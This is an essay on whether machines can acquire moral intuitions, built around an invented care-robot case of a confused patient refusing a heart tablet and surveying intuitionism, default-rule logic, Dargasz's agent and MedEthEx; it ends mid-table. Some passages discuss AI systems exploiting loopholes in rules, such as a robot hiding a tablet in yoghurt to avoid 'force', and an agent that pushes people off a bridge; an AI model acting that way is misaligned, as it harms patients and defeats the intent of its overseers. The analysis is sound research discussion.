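# Whether machines can acquire moral intuitions, and what a robot would need to judge moral questions in medicine

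## What a moral intuition is, and what a medical robot would have to judge

A moral intuition is an immediate, confident judgment that something is right or wrong, made without working through an argument. Philosophers have disagreed for more than three centuries about what such judgments are and whether they amount to knowledge. A newer question is whether a machine could have moral intuitions, or could at least learn to judge as people with good ones do. Medicine is a natural setting for this question because a robot that hands out medicines will eventually have a patient who refuses them.

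In an invented example, the tablet case, an 82-year-old woman on a care ward refuses the evening heart tablet that a robot has brought her. She seems slightly confused tonight. Missing one dose is a small risk to her, but missing three would be a serious one. Her daughter asks the robot to hide the tablet in some yoghurt. The robot could do that, accept the refusal, try to persuade her, come back in an hour, or fetch a nurse. A verdict is the answer that a person or machine gives on this case, such as "accept the refusal".

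In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, critical care nurses accepted robots only if they were supervised and a nurse was accountable for them. Robots giving medicines was one of the things that worried them most. One nurse said a robot should not do it at all for now, though he could imagine allowing it later if he were watching.

### What an intuition is

Many people who hear the tablet case will immediately think that the yoghurt is wrong. Some, perhaps those who have looked after a parent with dementia, will immediately think that it is fine. Both reactions are moral intuitions by the definition that *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević, 2024) takes from recent moral psychology. On this definition, a moral intuition represents something or someone as right, wrong, good, bad, obligatory or permissible.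 It is automatic, meaning that it comes quickly, without effort or choice. It is also strong, in that the person holds it with considerable confidence, which sets it apart from a guess and inclines her to act on it.

A moral intuition can be narrow or broad. Cecchini and colleagues count as intuitions both the thought that torturing a cat for fun is wrong and the thought that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. Similarly, someone might have the intuition that this patient's medicine shouldn't be hidden in her yoghurt without the broader one that nobody should deceive a patient, or the reverse. Broad intuitions tend to be vague but win wider agreement than narrow ones, which are the kind a robot at a bedside would need.

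Automatic judgments can still respond to reasons, though the person may be unable to find those reasons afterwards. Dario Cecchini's earlier paper, *Are moral intuitions intellectual perceptions?* (2022), discusses the best-known demonstration, by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues. Haidt's team told people about a brother and sister on holiday from college who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many interviewees judged this wrong but could not explain why.

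People revise confident moral judgments less often than shallow ones, so a strong intuition is a fair guide to what someone values. It is a less reliable guide to what is right because, as Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge, a sincere and stable intuition can still be racist or misinformed. They want researchers to filter intuitions for bias before anyone aligns a machine with them.

Many philosophers reject this definition and hold that an intuition is a seeming, a state that comes before judgment and may conflict with it. Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, a July 2026 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares this to perception. A stick half in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, taking the organs of one healthy, unwilling person to save five others may still seem wrong to someone who believes that only consequences matter and judges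 that it would be right.

Michael Huemer, who defends this view, combines it with a principle he calls phenomenal conservatism. If something seems true to you, and you believe it for that reason, your belief has some justification, though other evidence can defeat it. The seeming doesn't have to be reliable, so someone whom a demon had deceived about everything would still be justified in believing that things were as they seemed. Critics who think justification depends on some real connection with the facts find this too permissive.

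Elijah Chudnoff and John Bengson go further and treat intuition as a kind of intellectual perception, in which a person seems to be aware of the very fact that makes the thought true. Cecchini replies that moral intuitions can be explained without this. A fear of bungee jumping can persist even when the person knows the jump is safe, and a stubborn moral intuition might be a similar emotion, or a fast belief that a slower one has failed to displace. He also points out that intuitions vary with culture and habit far more than visual illusions do, and that they weaken a little under contrary reflection, whereas a stick in water still looks just as bent. The weakening is weak evidence, since it is a slight effect reported by one researcher. Still, Cecchini seems right that the perceptual account assumes more than it needs to, and his objection doesn't undermine the simpler idea that an intuition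 is a seeming.

Whether a machine can have intuitions depends largely on this dispute. If an intuition is a fast, confident judgment, an engineer could hope to build a machine that has them. But if it is a seeming, there has to be someone to whom things seem a certain way, and a robot could give all the right answers on the ward without having any intuitions.

An older tradition focuses on moral truths themselves. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, held that certain general moral principles are self-evident, as the axioms of mathematics are. He meant that someone who has reached "sufficient mental maturity" and attends to them properly can see that they are true without proof, not that they are obvious from birth. He thought people come to see these principles through particular cases. They find that two matches and two matches make four, then that two balls and two balls do,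 and on reflection they see that two and two must always make four. Likewise, someone sees that it is right to keep one promise, then another, and comes to see that any promise creates a claim.

What Ross thought self-evident was a set of prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is a duty that holds unless a weightier duty in the same situation overrides it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if she can help the victims of an accident, yet the promise goes on counting for something. Ross listed seven such duties, without claiming that the list was complete:

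- fidelity, which covers keeping promises and not lying
- reparation for one's own past wrongs
- gratitude
- justice
- beneficence
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, which he took to be more binding than beneficence.

In the tablet case these duties conflict. Hiding the tablet would probably do the woman good, but it would also be a kind of lie. Ross had no formula for such conflicts. He called a judgment about what to do in a particular situation a "considered opinion (it is never more)", and compared it to judging a whole poem beautiful, which nobody deduces from its particular beauties and defects. Although everyone calls Ross an intuitionist, he would be sure only that deceiving her counts against hiding the tablet in the yoghurt, and unsure whether doing so would be wrong overall. A robot that followed him faithfully would be certain of its principles but unsure what to do in each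 case.

Bedke reports that most recent intuitionists have moved away from self-evidence. On the standard definition, from the philosopher Robert Audi, a proposition is self-evident if an adequate understanding of it is enough to justify believing it. Sarah McGrath gives a difficult case, the claim that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. This is obvious to ordinary people, but someone might understand the claim perfectly and still not be justified in believing it, presumably because she has never learned what smoking does. A verdict on the yoghurt seems similar, because it depends on facts about heart drugs, missed doses and the state of one woman's mind.

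### What the robot would have to judge

The principles of medical ethics are respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made this list standard, and it overlaps with Ross's. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, explain the first three in terms that suit the tablet case. Respect for autonomy means respecting a patient's right to control her own health outcomes, beneficence means acting to make her health as good as possible, and non-maleficence means neither harming her nor exposing her to risks of harm. Justice concerns fair shares, and it matters a little even here, since other patients have to wait while the robot coaxes one.

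Respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal, and beneficence favours getting the tablet into her. Non-maleficence is harder to apply, because missed doses may harm her, but so may hiding the tablet in yoghurt, if she finds out and stops trusting her food. Soares and colleagues merged beneficence with non-maleficence in their experiment, on the ground that overriding a refusal both brings benefit and avoids harm. That is reasonable when the only choice is whether to accept the refusal. If deception were also an option, merging the two principles would obscure the harm it might cause.

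Autonomy protects a choice only if the patient is able to make it. Decision-making capacity is a patient's ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular treatment decision. Hawkins and Charland's *Decision-Making Capacity* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised 2020) lists four abilities that nearly all theorists require. The patient must be able to express a choice, understand the basic facts, reason with them (for instance by weighing risks against benefits), and appreciate that they apply to her. The last ability is the most easily missed. Hawkins and Charland describe a confused elderly woman who can repeat her surgeons' warning that she may die unless they amputate her gangrenous feet, but who then talks about what she will do once her feet have healed.

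Capacity in this sense is specific to one decision at one time. A drug may make a patient drowsy and then wear off. Someone with moderate dementia may become more disoriented in strange surroundings or with a person she does not know, so assessors should try to see her at her best. This is awkward for a robot, whose unfamiliar presence may make her worse. If she is "slightly confused tonight", that is a reason to assess her again, perhaps in an hour and with a nurse she likes, but it does not by itself settle whether she has capacity.

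Hawkins and Charland write that, not long ago, doctors often assumed that a patient who refused good treatment must be incapable of deciding. Clinicians now take it as a working rule that neither disagreement with medical advice nor a diagnosis such as dementia shows incapacity. They look instead at how the patient reaches her decision. The underlying abilities come in degrees, but the finding on capacity has to be yes or no because somebody must have the final say.

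If the mother lacks the capacity to make this decision, someone else decides for her, usually a family member. So the daughter's request might carry authority, but only after a finding that her mother lacks capacity, and only if the daughter is the person who then decides. Even then, her mother's wishes would still count. Patients who cannot make a decision often have strong wishes, and carers have reason to follow them where they can. Forcing treatment on a patient may also make her lose the trust that her future care depends on.

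Theorists disagree about whether the number of missed doses affects the woman's capacity to refuse. Some hold that a riskier refusal requires a higher level of ability, so with the same grasp of her situation she could have the capacity to refuse one tablet but not the third in a row. Critics answer that higher stakes don't change her abilities. Hawkins and Charland compare her to a cookery student who fails to make a perfect omelette one time in ten, whether failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or losing her place at chef school. They conclude that the higher standard has more to do with protection than with ability. That seems right, though it doesn't make the standard a bad idea. But a robot could not apply it by examining the patient alone. It would also have to know how many doses she had already missed and what would happen to her if she missed another.

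### Three questions in one

"Can a machine have moral intuitions?" combines three questions, and people who seem to disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different ones. The first is whether a machine can produce fast, unreasoned verdicts like ours. The second is whether those verdicts give anyone a reason to believe them. The third is whether the machine feels anything. The later sections on rules, principles learned from ethicists, language models and noticing the relevant facts mainly address the first question. The sections on whose judgments a machine should learn from, clinical tests and handing a decision over to a person mainly address the second. The third is covered in a separate section on feeling and consciousness.

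Discussion of function often starts from the philosopher James Moor's classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). In it, a machine is an ethical impact agent if its actions have good or bad effects on people, intended or not. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards in its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example. A dispenser that will not release two doses within an hour is an implicit agent. The tablet case calls for an explicit agent, the kind Moor thought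 researchers should aim for.

Intuition doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It is automatic, like the reflexes of Moor's implicit agents, but it responds to an open-ended range of situations, as only his explicit agents do. Moor thought explicit agents would adjust general principles to fit the case, though he allowed that a neural network might pick up ethical insight through training. Language models now make this a real possibility. A language model is a neural network that developers train on text to predict what comes next. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) describes how they then shape it with human feedback so that it answers questions. Anyone can type the tablet case into a language model and get a verdict within seconds.

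A separate question is whether to believe such a verdict, since even human intuitions can be unreliable. Bedke reviews experiments in which people judged whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of five. In 1996 Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill found that people on average slightly disagreed with diverting it when the question was worded in terms of the one who would die, and slightly agreed when it was worded in terms of the five who would live. The order of the questions also shifted their answers. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that nobody should rely on a moral intuition before checking that it is free of such effects. Bedke thinks this goes too far. He argues that the experiments recorded approval, which may not be the same as intuition, that a shift in degree need not make a judgment unreliable, and that results about a few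 trolley cases do not extend to every moral belief. His point about degree is weaker against the 1996 result, where the average crossed from disagreement to agreement. His point about generalising is a good one, and it also means that someone would have to check intuitions about medical cases separately.

Huemer's principle gives a person some reason to trust what seems true to her, but it gives a nurse no reason to trust a robot's moral verdicts, because they reflect what seems true to the robot, if anything does, and not what seems true to her. She needs grounds for thinking that the verdicts are usually right, as she would with a thermometer's readings. She can check a thermometer against another instrument, but there is no agreed instrument for checking moral verdicts. The obvious substitute is to ask people what they think of the robot's conduct, which gives mixed results.

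Soares and colleagues gave 524 people, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, one of eight versions of a story in which a patient refuses medication. The carer was a human or a robot, argued from the benefits of taking the medicine or the losses of refusing it, and then either accepted the refusal or overrode it. Participants found it more acceptable to respect the refusal. They rated the carer who did so as warmer, but also as less competent and less trustworthy. Tuning a robot for moral approval would therefore produce different behaviour from tuning it for trust. Soares and colleagues also summarise six earlier studies by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, in which people judged a robot more harshly than a human for medicating a patient by force, but judged the two alike when they respected the refusal. So people's judgments of a robot's conduct depend partly on the fact that it is a robot.

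Moor preferred to test a machine by asking for its justifications, since humans disagree so much about the answers. Haidt's interviewees would have failed this test, and a machine could pass it by giving good arguments unrelated to how it reached its verdict. Moor also saw that competence does not settle who should decide. A person might reasonably prefer to choose her next meal herself, even if a robot could choose it very well.

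He did not think that a machine needed consciousness to be an explicit ethical agent. A chess program plays good chess without feeling anything, and he argued that what matters in ethics, too, is that the machine gets the necessary information and processes it acceptably. His argument works if experience is separate from function and evidence, which some philosophers deny. Sabine Roeser holds that moral emotions are felt judgments through which people gain access to moral truths, and Antti Kauppinen holds that indignation presents an injustice to us somewhat as sight presents a colour. If either is right, a robot that felt nothing about the yoghurt would lack the means by which people ordinarily find out that it was wrong, and would need another way to find out.

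People's reactions to a machine's answers cannot settle whether it feels anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral competence from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility, and from moral status, which concerns whether a thing can be wronged or harmed. The paper argues that high ratings of a model's moral answers show how people evaluate its output, not whether the model has moral understanding.

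## How following a rule differs from having an intuition

A nurse who immediately feels that the yoghurt is wrong does not feel as if she is applying a rule. She may still be applying one, as people apply the grammar of their own language without being able to state it. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether moral intuitions work this way, and their accounts of how people acquire them suggest different ways to build a machine that has them.

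### Where moral intuitions come from

In his 2001 paper *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt argued that a moral judgment usually begins with a flash of approval or disapproval. The person then looks for reasons, mostly to persuade other people, and those reasons affect others mainly by triggering new intuitions. Haidt called this account social intuitionism. He allowed that private reasoning can change a person's mind, but thought it seldom does. He also thought that evolution supplies the initial dispositions and that a child's culture, especially her peers, strengthens some and lets others fade. So the nurse's feeling about the yoghurt would come from her upbringing and her years among other nurses, and she would cite the principle of autonomy only afterwards.

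A machine built on Haidt's model would reach a verdict first and compose its reasons afterwards, so those reasons would not be a reliable record of how it reached the verdict. It would also need others to challenge its judgments, as Haidt describes people doing for one another. A robot trained once and then left alone would not get that correction.

The philosopher Hanno Sauer accepts that most moral judgments are fast but thinks Haidt looks for the reasoning at the wrong moment. A person reasons about a kind of case, perhaps many times, until the conclusion becomes a habit, much as a driver stops thinking about the gears. A student nurse might work out slowly, in a seminar, why hiding medicine is deceptive, and ten years later recognize this immediately. Her intuition is automatic, but its content came from reasoning, and she can still revise it if she finds a flaw in the reasons. An engineer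 who agreed with Sauer might work through cases with a slow, explicit procedure, train a fast system on the results, and return to the slow procedure whenever someone challenged a verdict.

If Sauer is right, people who leave their moral reasoning to a machine may stop forming good intuitions of their own. Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, raises this worry about "moral calculators", devices that would help people deliberate. Relying on an ordinary calculator may do little harm because it gets its sums right, but a moral calculator would have a limited stock of moral concepts, and Herzog expects its users' thinking to become similarly limited. He supports this with a thought experiment and no data, so it remains a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

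Peter Railton, another philosopher, thinks that intuitions come from a learning system. In his view, the brain uses emotion to track what is good or bad for a person and those around her, comparing expectations with outcomes and adjusting. Someone experienced may therefore sense that a conversation is going wrong before she can say why. Railton also argues that people who condemn the brother and sister in Haidt's story may be responding to the risk the pair took, as they would if the two had played Russian roulette and survived. That seems plausible, and it weakens Haidt's evidence, because a person can respond to a good reason without being able to name it.

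Railton's account is the closest of these to existing engineering. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for the results of its actions, also works by correcting predictions of value. But to learn about the yoghurt this way, a robot would have to hide tablets many times and observe what happens when patients discover them, and no hospital would allow that. Whether such learning needs felt emotion is covered in the later section on feeling and consciousness.

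John Mikhail and Marc Hauser think that people are born with a moral grammar. Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) follows Noam Chomsky's linguistics, in which an inborn grammar explains how children master a language from limited evidence. Mikhail argues that people can judge endless new cases only if they have rules that generate the judgments, and that children draw moral distinctions too fine for anyone to have taught them. Most people would let a bystander divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one, but would not let him push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Mikhail explains the difference by arguing that people tacitly know two rules familiar to lawyers. One forbids intentional battery, which is roughly deliberate contact with someone's body that is harmful or unwanted. Under the other, the principle of double effect, harm is worse when it is the means to a good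 end than when it is a side effect. Pushing the man is battery, and it is the means of saving the five.

Hiding the tablet in the yoghurt fits this pattern quite well, since it uses deception to put a drug into the woman's body without her consent. If Mikhail is right, an engineer could in principle write the grammar down and install it. But he claims only "modest support" for the hypothesis, and Joshua Greene and colleagues attribute the same verdicts to emotional responses inherited from other primates, together with a general capacity for abstract reasoning. The approach still has defenders, including Mahlmann (2023) in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*. Even a complete account of battery and double effect would leave much of the tablet case unresolved, because neither rule specifies how confused a patient must be before her refusal stops counting.

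### Guided by a rule, or only described by one

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that a rule guides. A falling stone fits the law of falling bodies, but nothing in the stone represents that law. A printed table guides a pharmacist who looks up a dose in it, so changing the table changes the dose she hands out. Mikhail needs something in between, a rule that guides people who cannot state it. His two rules may predict the trolley verdicts very well even if they didn't produce them, because the processes that Haidt and Railton describe could lead to the same verdicts.

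The distinction matters more for machines, because two robots that agree in every test may work differently inside. Suppose one care robot's program has a line that forbids giving a medicine the patient refuses. Another robot has learned from thousands of nurses' verdicts, and it has also withheld refused medicines in every test so far. The first robot follows the rule, while the second only behaves as if it did. If the hospital changes its policy, a programmer can edit the first robot's rule, but the second has no such line, so someone must retrain it and test it again.

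The two robots may also respond differently to a new case, such as a patient who says nothing and clamps her mouth shut. The first robot's response depends on what its programmers meant by "refuses", while the second's depends on what the nurses' cases had in common, which might be something nobody noticed, such as the word "no".

The second robot is more like a person with intuitions, at least as Haidt and Railton understand them. The first robot is not better for following a rule, because a rule can lead it to the same bad verdict every time, and even a good verdict may come from the wrong rule. Moral competence requires that a verdict come from the considerations that make it right, so a robot that accepted refusals because its program told it to minimise complaints would lack moral competence.

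### Whether a rule book could be enough

Ross thought general principles at least tell us which facts count for or against an action. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies this. He is a particularist, meaning he thinks good moral judgment does not depend on general principles. His main premise is holism about reasons, the claim that a fact which favours an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library. Similarly, the daughter's request counts for much less if her mother can decide for herself.

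Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned this line of thought against autonomous machines in 2015. They were writing about weapons and hoped that their objections would not condemn other autonomous technology, but the following argument would apply to a care robot too if it worked:

- No set of rules that a morally ignorant person could apply correctly would capture good moral judgment.
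- A machine can only follow rules of that kind.
- So no machine can have good moral judgment.

Holism does not establish the premise about rules, because a general rule can have general exceptions, such as "return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it". John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) formalizes this reply with a logic in which the force of a fact varies from case to case while the rules stay fixed. Some particularists have tried to accommodate default reasons, which count for or against an act unless something undermines them. In *Particularism and Default Reasons*, Vayrynen (2004) argues that such reasons cannot by themselves favor particularism, because how widely they hold depends on what the world happens to be like. People who believe in principles can use default reasons just as well.

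A particularist may answer that the exceptions never end. This claim is separate from holism and harder to refute. But even if it is true of morality as a whole, it could be false, or nearly false, of giving out the evening medicines on one ward.

Wittgenstein offers better support for the premise. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, use his claim that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. If the hospital tells a robot never to force medicine on a patient, the robot may hide the tablet in yoghurt, since that involves no force. If the hospital then forbids hiding tablets, the robot may hand the tablet over openly and call it a vitamin. Badea and Artus compare this to the "flying wedge" in early American football, where a whole team linked arms and charged ahead of the ball carrier. No rule forbade it, but the sport outlawed it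 because it was dangerous and made the game dull, even though the rules didn't mention skill or flair. Badea and Artus conclude that people interpret rules by values that lie outside them. They add that the risk grows with the machine's power to affect the world, so a robot with hands and access to the kitchen is more worrying than a locked dispenser.

This argument doesn't show that a rule's user is likely to choose a strange interpretation, even if the rule permits endless interpretations. Nurses, like machines, learn rules from a finite number of words and examples, and they mostly agree on what counts as forcing someone. Badea and Artus still want moral machines, but ones that interpret their rules in light of the values behind them.

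The premise about machines is much weaker. Every program is a finite set of instructions, but those instructions need not be moral rules. A neural network's instructions are to multiply and add numbers set by training, and a morally ignorant person could not use those numbers as a guide to conduct. If the instructions counted as rules just because they are finite and exact, the same would apply to a nurse's brain. It is finite too, and if its workings can be described exactly, the argument would show that she has no moral judgment either. So uncodifiability counts against robots that run entirely on written moral rules, but it has little force against learned systems. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also suggest that moral judgment may need moral perception, imagination or experience, but those claims need separate arguments.

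Learned systems also face the interpretation problem, which Badea and Artus extend to any machine that can find new ways of reaching its goals. A finite set of examples, like a rule, can be continued in endlessly many ways. The robot that learned from nurses may therefore have learned the wrong pattern, just as the robot with written rules may misapply a word.

### Default rules and their ranking

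A defender of rules can concede that they all have exceptions. A default rule holds unless something defeats it, much like one of Ross's prima facie duties, and Horty's logic makes it possible to calculate with such rules. In the version that *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) summarises, a default theory has three parts, ⟨W, D, <⟩. W is a set of facts, D is a set of rules of the form X → Y, and < ranks some of the rules above others, though it need not compare every pair. A hospital might start with three rules for the tablet case:

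- R1: if a medicine is due, give it.
- R2: if the patient refuses a medicine, do not give it.
- R3: if the patient is about to miss a third dose in a row, fetch a nurse.

R2 ranks above R1, and R3 has no ranking.

To reach a verdict, the robot looks for a set of rules it can consistently accept. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) defines which rules belong in such a set. A rule is triggered if the facts and the conclusions of the accepted rules, S, together make its condition true. A triggered rule is binding relative to S if those facts and conclusions do not contradict its conclusion and no triggered rule of higher rank contradicts it. S is a proper scenario if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it, written S = Binding(S).

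Tonight the tablet is due and the woman refuses it, so the facts trigger R1 and R2 but not R3. Accepting only R1 fails because R2 contradicts and outranks it, so R1 is not binding. Accepting both rules fails because "give it" contradicts "do not give it". Accepting neither fails because it leaves out R2, which would pass every test. Accepting only R2 passes, so the robot accepts the refusal. On the third evening the facts also trigger R3. Fetching a nurse doesn't contradict leaving the tablet in its cup, so the robot does both.

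Anyone can check this derivation, which is an advantage on a ward. The robot ignores the daughter and the mother's confusion only because no rule mentions either.

Now suppose the woman says she is refusing because her heart tablet has always been white and this one is pink. The drug is the same, but the pharmacy has changed supplier. The rules still require the robot to accept the refusal, whereas almost any nurse would explain the change of supplier.

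A programmer might reason that a refusal based on a mistake isn't a real refusal, and let the mistake switch R2 off. Horty calls this undercutting defeat, in which a fact removes the force of a reason without being a reason for the opposite. But with R2 switched off, nothing defeats R1, and the robot would give the woman her tablet while she was still refusing it. A better repair is to add a fourth rule, R4: if a refusal rests on a mistake about the medicine, explain the mistake and ask again. R4 does not contradict R2, so the robot would explain and keep withholding the tablet unless she agreed. The logic makes these repairs easy to compare, but the programmer still has to think of them and see that one is bad.

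Ranking rules also makes it hard to add reasons up. The woman's slight confusion, her past insistence on taking this drug and a second missed dose might each be too weak to justify fetching a nurse, but together be enough. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2016) list how reasons accumulate among the topics that earlier logics, including Horty's own, treated inadequately or left out.

Dargasz's 2025 design is meant to spare programmers from writing all the rules in advance. It builds on the proposal in *Acting for the Right Reasons* and combines default rules with reinforcement learning. The agent begins with no moral rules. When it acts wrongly, a "moral judge" tells it what it should have done and which fact was the reason. The agent then adds a rule linking that fact to that duty, and ranks it above every rule it had just acted on. MedEthEx, which the next section describes, learned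 from ethicists' verdicts on medical cases instead.

This procedure could teach a care robot R4, but it might also teach the robot a priority that nobody told it to adopt. If the correction came on the third evening, when the robot was acting on R2 and R3 together, it would rank explaining the pink tablet above fetching a nurse. If it later met a patient for whom it could not do both at once, it would stay and explain.

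Dargasz tested the agent in a simple simulated world, where it had to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fell into the water, and the agent could knock someone in by colliding with them on the bridge. The judge taught it to rescue people, to avoid pushing them, and to put rescue first when the two duties conflicted. The agent delivered the package in all 1,000 test runs. Someone ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the agent rescued them each time. The duties conflicted in 44 runs, and each time the agent pushed a person off the bridge.

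For comparison, Dargasz trained another agent on rewards alone, without explicit moral rules. Someone needed rescuing in 874 of its 1,000 runs, and the agent made every rescue without pushing anyone. It had learned that it had time to wait one step for the bridge to clear.

So the agent without moral rules behaved better. Dargasz replies that it had learned the peculiarities of one small world. It had learned to wait at the spot where a person was going to fall in, which would be useless if the spot moved. This reply is good for the waiting spot but weaker for the bridge. Letting someone step aside is sensible whenever there is probably time, and the rule-based agent could not consider whether there was time because its rules ignored probabilities, a limitation Dargasz acknowledges. In a version where a person in the water had a 30 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the rule-based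 agent's rescues failed in most of the runs, yet it still gave them priority over not pushing people. Knocking someone into a river is hard to defend when the rescue will probably fail.

The agent worked out its duties by reasoning explicitly from rules, but neural networks trained on rewards carried them out. The network for not pushing people had learned only to avoid actual collisions, so the agent would still walk onto an occupied bridge, which the judge counted as a violation. The judge was itself a program with fixed rules. Dargasz admits that this fits badly with the aim of not having to write the rules beforehand, and would like people, perhaps including ethicists, to replace the program.

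Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), including Dargasz, have since developed the design in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. Their main example is an imaginary AI therapist with two rules. It must protect sensitive data and follow the patient's expressed wishes, and the second rule ranks higher. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. This triggers only the data rule, which protects his location, so the system does nothing. A human adviser objects, and the system adds a rule to report foreseeable harm, ranking it above privacy. Then a patient sends the same message but also asks the therapist not to intervene.

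Reporting the danger now conflicts with following the patient's wish, and the system has no ranking for the two. Its moral part permits either action and leaves the choice to the ordinary AI model inside, which may estimate the risk or consider its own therapeutic goals. Jahn and colleagues count on this model's flexibility, but this leaves the hardest moral decision to the component that the rules were meant to constrain. The tablet case could easily go the same way, since it also sets a patient's wish against a danger to her. Jahn and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and have not yet fully evaluated the system.

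### What rules save, and where the cost returns

Following a rule can also take less computation. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examines how the amount of computation grows as a moral problem gets larger, and begins with the example of a salad bar. A customer whose rule is to take every ingredient she likes makes only one check per ingredient, or 1,000 checks for 1,000 ingredients, but she may combine ingredients that don't go together. To be sure of the best salad, she would have to consider every combination, and n ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 of them. With 30 ingredients that is 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years at one a second. Checking faster would help little, because each extra ingredient roughly doubles the number of combinations.

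Medicines work in a similar way. A robot can check ten drugs one at a time in ten steps, but it would miss any interactions between them. Checking every combination would take 1,023 steps. If Dancy is right about holism, the force of each moral fact also depends on which others are present, as with tomatoes and pineapple. A rule based on one or two facts is fast because it leaves out nearly all the combinations, which is also why it sometimes gives the wrong verdict.

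Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Stenseke argues that most problems posed by the main ethical theories are intractable in some part, especially if the machine must find the best answer rather than just a good one. Predicting consequences takes a lot of computation because plans and their possible effects multiply. Following rules avoids some of that prediction, but Stenseke finds that it is also hard to apply very general rules, deal with other agents who respond to what the machine does, derive duties logically, and settle what the words in the rules mean. Learning requires computation too.

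Reasoning with default rules can take a lot of computation. A robot that looked for a proper scenario by testing every possible set of rules would have eight sets to test with three rules and more than a billion with thirty. A sensible program would skip most of them, for instance by ignoring rules that the facts don't trigger, but a long rule book may still be slow to use.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but the results mostly concern worst cases and ideal answers, and nurses aren't perfect either. When the nurse decides about the yoghurt, she considers a few facts that seem important rather than a billion combinations of them. This makes her quick for much the same reason that a rule is quick, and she can miss things in the same way.

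## Principles and weights learned from ethicists' verdicts on medical cases

A nurse who reaches a quick verdict on the yoghurt may be unable to explain how she did it, but she can still tell others the verdict. Two teams built medical advisers by collecting ethicists' verdicts on cases and having a program work out what would reproduce them. MedEthEx (2005–2006) learned a principle that anyone can read, while METHAD (2022) learned a set of numerical weights. Language models now answer a far wider range of questions than either system could, but these two systems are small enough for a reader to follow the steps from the ethicists' verdicts to the machine's.

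### How MedEthEx learned a principle

The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson began with JEREMY, a program based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. A user estimated how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. This method is flawed because it can favour killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

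Ross's prima facie duties avoid this, but Ross left conflicts between them to judgment. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that a person who settles conflicts by intuition can rationalise whatever she already wanted to do. They looked for a procedure instead, inspired by John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises her general principles and her verdicts on particular cases in light of each other. Their program would find a principle that fitted some agreed verdicts, and they would then test that principle on other cases.

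They chose a single dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. Should she try again to change his mind, or accept his decision as final? Three of the principles of medical ethics bear on this (justice does not), and each action gets a whole number for each of them:

- Non-maleficence runs from +2, if the action will probably prevent severe harm, to −2, if it will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented. Lesser harms get +1 or −1.
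- Beneficence runs from +2, if the action will probably improve the patient's quality of life a great deal, to −2, if the other action would have done so.
- Respect for autonomy is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that the worker thinks is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that she thinks is.

A fully autonomous decision is based on an adequate understanding of the situation. It is also sufficiently free of outside constraints, such as pressure or lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain, drug effects or irrational fears.

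The team trained MedEthEx on four cases, relying on Susan Anderson and the work of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock for the verdicts. In case 1, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it. In case 2, a patient with a virus that must run its course refuses a drug for the symptoms because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. In case 3, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer. In case 4, a man with a large benign growth on his face refuses safe surgery because, his doctor believes, years of rejection have left him depressed.

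| Case | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' verdict | Preferred action minus the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept | −4, −4, 3 |
| 2. Virus | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept | 0, −2, 2 |
| 3. Chemotherapy | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again | 2, 2, −2 |
| 4. Surgery | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again | 0, 4, −2 |

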